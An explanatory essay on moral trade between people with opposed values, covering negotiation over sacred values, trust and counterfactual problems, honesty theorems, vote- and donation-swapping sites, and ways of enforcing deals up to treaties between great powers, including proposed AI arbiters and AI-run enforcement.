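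Laboratory studies may also make agreement look easier than it is. *Negotiation Impasses* (2022), a review of research on failed negotiations, found that the tasks in such studies bias people towards agreeing. It also points out that one side may not want a deal even when a deal would benefit both. Someone who thinks it is shameful to negotiate with an enemy may never do so, and experiments on people who have agreed to negotiate will leave them out.

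Mediators should not treat every agreement as a success. In the studies in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, people chose an option that was worse for them more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, many accepted deals worse than their best alternative.

### Which concessions to offer

Before making an offer, a mediator should ask each side which issues it would not trade for anything. Money and other practical benefits can help with the rest. When one side treats an issue as sacred, a better opening is for the other side to offer to give up something it also holds sacred, recognise a claim, or apologise.

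Each side may want the other to make such a gesture first. In 2006, a Hamas spokesman told Ginges and colleagues that talks about the right of return could begin once Israel had apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948. A former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. A mediator might therefore have to arrange for the apology and the recognition to come at the same time.

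When a trade needs money, paying it to a cause may cause less offence than paying the person who makes the concession. Paul would probably find it easier to give up meat in return for a donation to poor people than for cash for himself. Ord also suggests a special currency that people could spend only on moral services, which might ease their discomfort about exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones.

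Adding issues to a negotiation helps most when the two sides have different priorities or share a cause outside the dispute. To choose charities for his first survey, Pelc looked for issues on which people's opinions had little to do with their political party, and settled on public health, animal welfare and conservation.

But adding issues to a negotiation can backfire if one side sees them as compensation for giving up something sacred. Better water rights might look like an offer in exchange for Jerusalem. A mediator could negotiate water separately, but then neither side could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other. Separate talks still seem better when a large part of either public is absolutist. Otherwise, bargaining over everything together is probably better.

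Sometimes the parties can keep the same deal and describe it differently. Suppose the Local group thinks its home unit is holy. If it has to offer distant units for the 0.4 it lacks, it may feel that the others are making it buy its own holy land. Instead, Bliss and Wisdom could recognise the Local group's claim to the home unit, while the Local group recognises their claims to the other 99. Each group would end up with the same units as if the Local group had given up the most it was willing to trade.

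Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also recommend reframing to get around such obstacles. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. Reframing could also make a bad deal seem acceptable, so the Local group should still check whether it could have kept some of its distant units.

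## Making the agreement honest and enforceable

Once people accept the terms of a deal, each side has to believe that the other will keep its promise and wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Ord calls these *factual trust* and *counterfactual trust*, and considers insufficient trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade.

### Two kinds of trust

This deal is harder to check than a purchase of apples, which buyers can look at before paying. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and he has to keep his promise for as long as the deal lasts. But the usual remedies for a lack of factual trust still help. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and she can ask him for a deposit that he would lose if he ate meat. No court would order Paul to eat vegetables, but contracts can be enforced without such orders. Courts don't order actors to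 make films, for example, but an actor who breaks a contract risks losing money.

Receipts can show that Victoria gave 1 per cent of her income, but not that she would have given less without the deal. She may not know this herself. Ord thinks contract law can do nothing about this problem. Courts estimate what would have happened when they award damages, but they can usually look at prices or wages, and there are few records of Paul's intentions. A longer deal gives both people more to lose by cheating, but it is harder to say what Paul would have eaten ten years from now than what he would have eaten this year.

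Ord therefore recommends deals of about a year between friends, or between people known for their good character. Friends are more likely to be honest about what they would otherwise have done. But he notes that friends often want to help each other anyway, so a friend's promise may make less difference than a stranger's.

A person's moral theory can also affect how much others can trust them. Once Christopher has paid Oxfam, Rebecca could do more good on her own view by secretly breaking their deal. Ord accepts that most forms of consequentialism would require her to cheat if nobody could enforce the deal and her reputation would not suffer. Someone with a strict rule against breaking promises would be a safer partner, so consequentialists may be the hardest people to trade with even though they have the most reason to make moral trades.

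### Paying for what would have happened anyway

*Counterfactual Trust* (Kaufman, 2014) argues that when an ordinary trade depends heavily on trusting what the other party would have done without the deal, it is nearly always extortion. Buying milk doesn't require much of this trust, because nobody worries that the shop would otherwise have given them the milk for free. Kaufman contrasts this with a neighbour who offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block your view of the ocean. If he wants the extra storey, but less than you want the view, you would both gain from the payment. But you can't tell whether he wants to build or only wants the fee. Kaufman thinks this is why we forbid such deals.

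Like Ord, he worries that people would eat meat just to be paid to stop. Selling a change you have already decided to make is even easier. Suppose Victoria makes an open offer to 1,000 meat eaters to donate money if they give up meat. Fifty were about to give it up anyway and will accept any donation. The other 950 each have a minimum donation that would persuade them, and these minimums are spread evenly between $0 and $1,900.

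| Donation per person | People who would have changed anyway | People who change because of the offer | Cost per real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | 50 | $200 |
| $400 | 50 | 200 | $500 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 500 | $1,100 |

If she pays $100 per person, half of her money changes nobody's diet. She might still think $200 per real change was a bargain, so a lack of counterfactual trust makes trade more expensive but doesn't always rule it out. But she has to guess how many people were about to change anyway, and if her offer tempts others to start eating meat, even a good guess will soon be out of date.

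She could pay only for improvements on people's past behaviour. That would exclude people who were already vegetarians, but not those who were about to become vegetarians anyway. It would also penalise anyone who had reformed early and give people a reason to behave badly before the records began.

Kaufman adds that charities make counterfactual claims too. A charity that says it can save a life for a certain sum has a reason to quote a low figure, and another donor might have paid if you hadn't. He thinks good independent evaluation can mostly deal with this. But compromise charities raise another problem. If Rebecca and Christopher fill a gap in Oxfam's budget, a donor who would otherwise have filled it may fund something else. That matters little if the donor shares their values. But people with very different values also like Oxfam, and Rebecca and Christopher might dislike what those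 people fund instead.

### Why it is hard to reward honesty

Two theorems show how hard it is to design a procedure in which people do best by telling the truth.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that always picks one winner without using chance, lets voters rank the options in any order, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one voter dictates every result, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misstating their ranking. Suppose 45 people want to farm a valley, 35 want a managed reserve, and 20 want a wilderness but like the reserve second best. If the option with the most votes wins and everyone votes honestly, the farmers win. The wilderness group can get the reserve instead by claiming to like it best.

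The theorem has useful exceptions. If the only question is how much of the valley to protect, and everyone likes an amount less the further it is from their ideal, choosing the median ideal gives nobody a reason to lie. Chance can also help, because under Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting, people who aren't trading votes can't do better than to vote for their real favourite.

The *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem* of 1983 is about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item and can't be sure that a trade would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if both take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside money, no procedure can guarantee a trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

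To see why, suppose Victoria would donate money in return for Paul being vegetarian for a year. The most she would donate and the least he would accept are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Each writes down a figure. If hers is at least as high as his, they make the deal, and she donates the amount halfway between the two figures.

If both were honest, they would make every worthwhile deal. But Victoria can get a better price by writing a lower figure, and Paul by writing a higher one. In one equilibrium, she offers two thirds of her true maximum plus about $83, and he asks for two thirds of his true minimum plus $250. Suppose she would pay up to $600 and he would accept as little as $450. She offers $483 and he asks for $550, so they miss a deal worth a combined $150 to them.

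In this equilibrium, they trade only if her maximum is at least $250 above his minimum. They make 56 per cent of the worthwhile deals and get 84 per cent of the possible gains, and no other procedure would achieve more on average. An outsider could make honesty the best strategy for both by charging Victoria the minimum that Paul states and donating the maximum that she states to his cause. Neither could then improve their own price by lying. But the outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages $167 per pair, as much as the trades are worth.

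#### Which assumptions matter for moral trade

The theorem applies only if the parties are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that Victoria would pay more than $500 and Paul would accept less, a fixed price of $500 would always work. Swapping donations one for one works similarly, because nobody can gain by haggling.

The theorem also assumes that people will misstate their valuations whenever they would gain from it. Someone with a rule against lying won't, and someone who cares a little about the other side's cause has less reason to, because a high price also helps something they value. People also have less reason to lie in a large market, where one person's stated valuation hardly affects the price.

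Other features of moral trade make agreement even harder. Some people would not give up a sacred value in exchange for anything. The theorem also takes valuations as fixed and assumes that everyone knows what will happen without a deal. Under that assumption, Paul can exaggerate how much he likes meat, but Victoria knows that he will eat it if they make no deal. If she doubts that too, they may miss even more deals.

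### Why two sides can reject a better bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is destructive and they could have agreed to something better for both. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. On average, the first can expect 50 from war and the second 30. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both.

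One reason states might still fight is *private information*. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. It might also have to keep real strengths secret, since a rival that learned of a planned attack could prepare for it.

Another is a *commitment problem*. Suppose the odds are even today, but the first state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. It may sincerely offer to keep splitting the territory equally. But next year it could expect 80 from a war, so it would insist on at least that much. The second state knows this, so it may prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 40. Similarly, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because the islands would have put the Soviet Union in a stronger position to demand more.

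Finally, the thing in dispute may be *indivisible*. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually add a payment or link the dispute to another issue. His argument is less reassuring for moral conflicts, because absolutists in the surveys by Ginges and colleagues became angrier when a peace deal included money.

| Cause of failure | Typical sign | What might help |
|---|---|---|
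| Private information | Both sides expect to win | Independent estimates, inspections or fixed terms |
| Commitment problem | Both like the terms, but one could profit by breaking them later | Small steps, deposits or limits on either side's growth |
| Indivisible issue | One side would give up other things, but no part of this one | Taking turns, a lottery or a symbolic concession |

A remedy for one cause of failure may do nothing for another. An independent estimate of each campaign's effectiveness could help opposed charities that overrate their own campaigns. But if two great powers already agree on their odds of winning, better estimates won't stop the winner from keeping everything.

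Fearon's account is about sides that calculate well and want the better bargain. It doesn't cover people who think negotiating is shameful, or leaders who benefit from a fight that harms their followers.

### Swapping votes

The best-known real market for moral trade began with the 2000 US presidential election. Most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so a vote for the Democrat Al Gore mattered far more in a closely contested "swing" state than in a safe one. Ralph Nader of the Green Party had no chance of winning, but his party would qualify for federal funding if he got 5 per cent of the national vote. So a Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader in return.

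Voteswap2000.com opened on 26 October and put people who wanted to swap votes in touch by email. It matched 5,041 people, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), but nobody knows how many of them swapped. The site didn't check where people lived and couldn't stop them from signing up several times, and the secret ballot meant that nobody could prove how they had voted. The site advised people to swap with someone they knew and trusted.

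Counterfactual trust was just as weak. Some of Nader's admirers in swing states had presumably already decided to vote for Gore to keep George W. Bush out. They could pose as committed Nader voters and get someone in a safe state to vote for Nader in exchange for a Gore vote they would have cast anyway.

The site lasted four days. California's Secretary of State, Bill Jones, threatened to prosecute its owners for corrupting the voting process, and they disabled the matching system. The owners of a similar site, votexchange2000.com, did the same when they heard. In Florida, Katherine Harris also said swapping was illegal. Orlando Weekly's *Swap the Vote* (2004) reports that when a lawyer pressed her for a statute, she replied that "a vote is to be voted, not traded or swapped."

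Nearly seven years later, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protected both the websites and the swaps. California had a valid interest in preventing fraud and corruption, but that didn't justify shutting down the matching systems completely. The court also held that Jones didn't have to pay damages, because the law had been unclear in 2000. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc* reports that the court declined to rehear the case in March 2008, though some judges dissented. The ruling binds federal courts only in the western states, and it covered swaps in which no money changed hands.

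Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. Nader fell well short of 5 per cent. Neither side of the trade got what it wanted, but that doesn't show the swaps were a bad bet.

VotePair revived vote swapping in 2004, this time mostly for supporters of the Democrat John Kerry. At one point it had matched 2,300 pairs and had 19,700 people waiting for a partner. *One reason votepair.org hasn't paired many voters*, a blog post that reports these figures, notes that Kerry had many more supporters than the minor parties and that more people lived in safe states than in swing states. Some people may also have distrusted the honour system. In an ordinary market, a shortage of partners would raise the price. Here, two Kerry supporters in safe states could have voted for a minor candidate in return for one vote in a swing state.

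By the eve of the 2016 election, Trump Traders, a site for opponents of Donald Trump, had matched 40,000 voters, according to a co-founder (Fortune, 2016). That is about eight times as many as voteswap2000.com matched. Legal safety seems to have helped, but the number of matches doesn't show how many people voted as agreed.

### Swapping donations

Repledge was a planned website that would cancel out opposing campaign donations, much as Rebecca and Christopher did. If people pledged $1,000 to one presidential candidate and $700 to the other, the site would send $1,400 to charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate.

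Its founders asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2012 whether this was legal. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) shows that the commissioners split 3–3 on each of two draft opinions, with the same three people on each side. An opinion needed four votes, so the FEC closed the request without issuing one.

A tied vote can still help the person who made the request. The commission also needs four votes to pursue a violation, so it is unlikely to act against them, as the law firm Covington explains in *The FEC Where a Tie Can Be Almost a Win* (2014). But some courts have held that a risk remains, and Zolt (2015) said in *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request* that Repledge would not operate without a favourable opinion.

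The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) approved this second request in November 2015, on the understanding that Repledge would treat both candidates identically and publish enough information for people to check the matching. Each fund drive would last one or two weeks. Repledge would charge about 1 per cent, and the payment company would place a hold on each donor's card until the matching was complete.

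Even so, Repledge never got beyond testing. According to *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, its founders told Neyman that the main obstacle was legal. They expected the political parties to sue over the lost money and thought the commission's ruling was open to more than one interpretation. They estimated that building something similar would cost about $250,000.

Neyman and two students tried anyway, with a project called Pact. In *Status update*, he reports that they emailed about 2,000 campaign donors and got five survey replies, all from Democrats. Three were interested, but only one also wanted to hear from Pact when it was ready to take donations. The team had calculated that it needed one such person for every 400 emails. Pelc found that over 80 per cent of people would accept a similar deal in an imaginary scenario. Cold emails are an unusually hard test, but the difference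 suggests that people are much less likely to take part in a deal than to find one acceptable. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a founder says that Pact ended mostly because it was nobody's first priority.

#### Donors who pretend to have a cause

Double Impact and DuelGood are later attempts at the same idea. DuelGood's *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations* gives the example of Alice, who would have given $100 to Planned Parenthood, and Bob, who would have given the same amount to the conservative group Focus on the Family. DuelGood sends both gifts to charities recommended by GiveWell instead.

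A commenter pointed out that Bob might have planned to give his $100 to those charities all along. He could then pose as a Focus on the Family donor and take $100 away from Planned Parenthood at no cost to himself. Alice would think she had stopped a donation that Bob never intended to make. Another commenter argued that such a site would attract cheats more strongly than honest donors, because cheats give up nothing.

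One partial solution is for donors to hand over the money at the start, with instructions to send it to their stated cause unless an opponent matches it. Repledge's card holds would have worked this way. Suppose Bob cares only about GiveWell's charities. If he gives them $100 directly, they get $100. If he instead uses the site to pledge $100 to a cause he doesn't care about, they get $200 if an opponent matches him and nothing otherwise, so he gains by cheating only if his chance of a match is better than even.

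Unfortunately, he can improve his chances by pledging to whichever side has less money, where a match is almost certain. He could also wait to see where his pledge goes before deciding how to spend the rest of his budget.

Neyman considered sending half of every matched pledge to the donor's stated candidate. A matched pair would then give $100 to charity in total, no more than Bob could have given alone. But honest donors would also lose half the benefit. Neyman guessed this wasn't worth it, though sending a small share, such as 5 per cent, might discourage some cheats. Checking people's past political donations would be less wasteful, but would exclude new donors.

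Even honest donors may not want such a site to grow too large. Suppose two campaigns have $1 billion each and cancel all of it. Anyone who gave $1 million directly to one of them would then pay for the only advertisements in the race. So the temptation to free-ride grows as more people take part. Donors can also keep their promise to the site and still give to an independent political group.

### Ways of enforcing a deal

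None of these sites could make people keep their promises outside the site. The main methods of enforcement rely on different conditions:

| Method | What it assumes | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Both sides expect to deal again and soon notice cheating | Common in ordinary trade |
| Escrow (a third party holds the stakes) | The stakes already exist, and someone trusted can tell who broke the deal | Common in ordinary trade, little used for moral trade |
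| Courts | The deal is lawful and either side can prove a breach | Common for contracts, doubtful for promises of future windfalls |
| Balanced growth | Each power can see the other's strength, and no single breach is decisive | Partial precedents in arms control |
| AI arbiter | Both sides trust the model and the wording of the question, and someone enforces its answer | Untested for deals this large |
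| AI self-commitment | Each side can verify the other's system, and nobody can tamper with it | Untested |
| Joint AI enforcer | Neither side can capture it | Untested |

Repeated dealing deters cheating if future deals are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher repeat their deal every year, and either will end it for good if the other cheats. Using the earlier made-up utilities, Rebecca gets 8 a year by cooperating, or 14 once and nothing afterwards by cheating. She should cooperate if the deal has at least a 43 per cent chance of continuing each year. If Christopher would take an extra year to discover the cheating, that chance must be at least 65 per cent. If both know which year will be the last, each has a reason to cheat that year, and therefore less reason to cooperate in earlier years.

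An escrow deposit deters cheating only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If eating meat in secret is worth $200 a year to Paul, and he has a one in ten chance of getting caught, he must deposit more than $2,000. That is a lot of money to leave with someone to secure a donation of several hundred dollars, so better monitoring might be cheaper than a bigger deposit.

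Courts and escrow work less well for deals about future wealth. Forethought points out that people can't put wealth they don't yet have into escrow. If a government auctions rights to the stars, people could bet today's money and use their winnings to bid in the auction. But if the government gives everyone a free share, they would have to promise part of a future windfall, and common law courts generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can trade the resources, people might trade political influence instead. Swapping votes is effectively legal in the US, though selling them is illegal in most democracies.

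An AI arbiter could decide who had won a bet like Ava and Ben's. Forethought suggests that the parties first agree on tests of the model's fairness and rigour. The arbiter would have no personal ties to either side, and its biases might be easier to examine than a human's. But it could not collect the winnings. Judging what someone would have done without a deal would also be much harder for it than checking whether they kept a promise.

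### Deals between great powers

No court can enforce an agreement between two great powers, and sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a power that can take nearly everything by breaking its word. Forethought's most familiar proposal is to turn one huge deal into many small ones. Both powers would grow at the same rate, so that neither can ever overpower the other, and would retaliate against small breaches before they become large ones.

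Arms control treaties have used parts of this approach. The US and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear weapons with satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both would remain vulnerable. But if one power secretly develops a technology that gives it a decisive lead, the other may not notice until it is too late to retaliate.

The powers could also start with a limited deal, perhaps covering only resources they could use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But whichever power has grown stronger by the next negotiation will demand better terms. Both might race to get ahead as the date approaches, and they would lose much of the benefit of agreeing while the odds were even.

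AI systems might make longer commitments possible. Each power could have a system retaliate if the other broke the deal, even if its own leaders wanted to back down by then. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but imagines a version that could respond proportionately to a small breach. A power could also install a system that would damage its own side if that side cheated. In either case, the rival would have to verify what the system would do, which could be as hard as monitoring weapons.

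A more ambitious proposal is for the powers to build a joint military force, run by AI systems that would enforce the treaty. In the past, a world police force strong enough to do this would have been the first thing everyone tried to capture. Forethought thinks designing the AI systems jointly could in principle make their motives easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. That is a large assumption, since the whole agreement would depend on these systems. Alternatively, the powers could gradually merge some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy, so that splitting up would hurt both powers.

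Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. It notes that people may reasonably sign a deal that could fail. Suppose the two powers with even odds agree to split the 10,000 units equally. If a failed deal only returns them to the original gamble, they lose nothing by trying. But if one power disarms and the other doesn't, failure could leave the one that disarmed with a single unit. A power with logarithmic utility should then sign only if the deal has more than about a 54 per cent chance of lasting.
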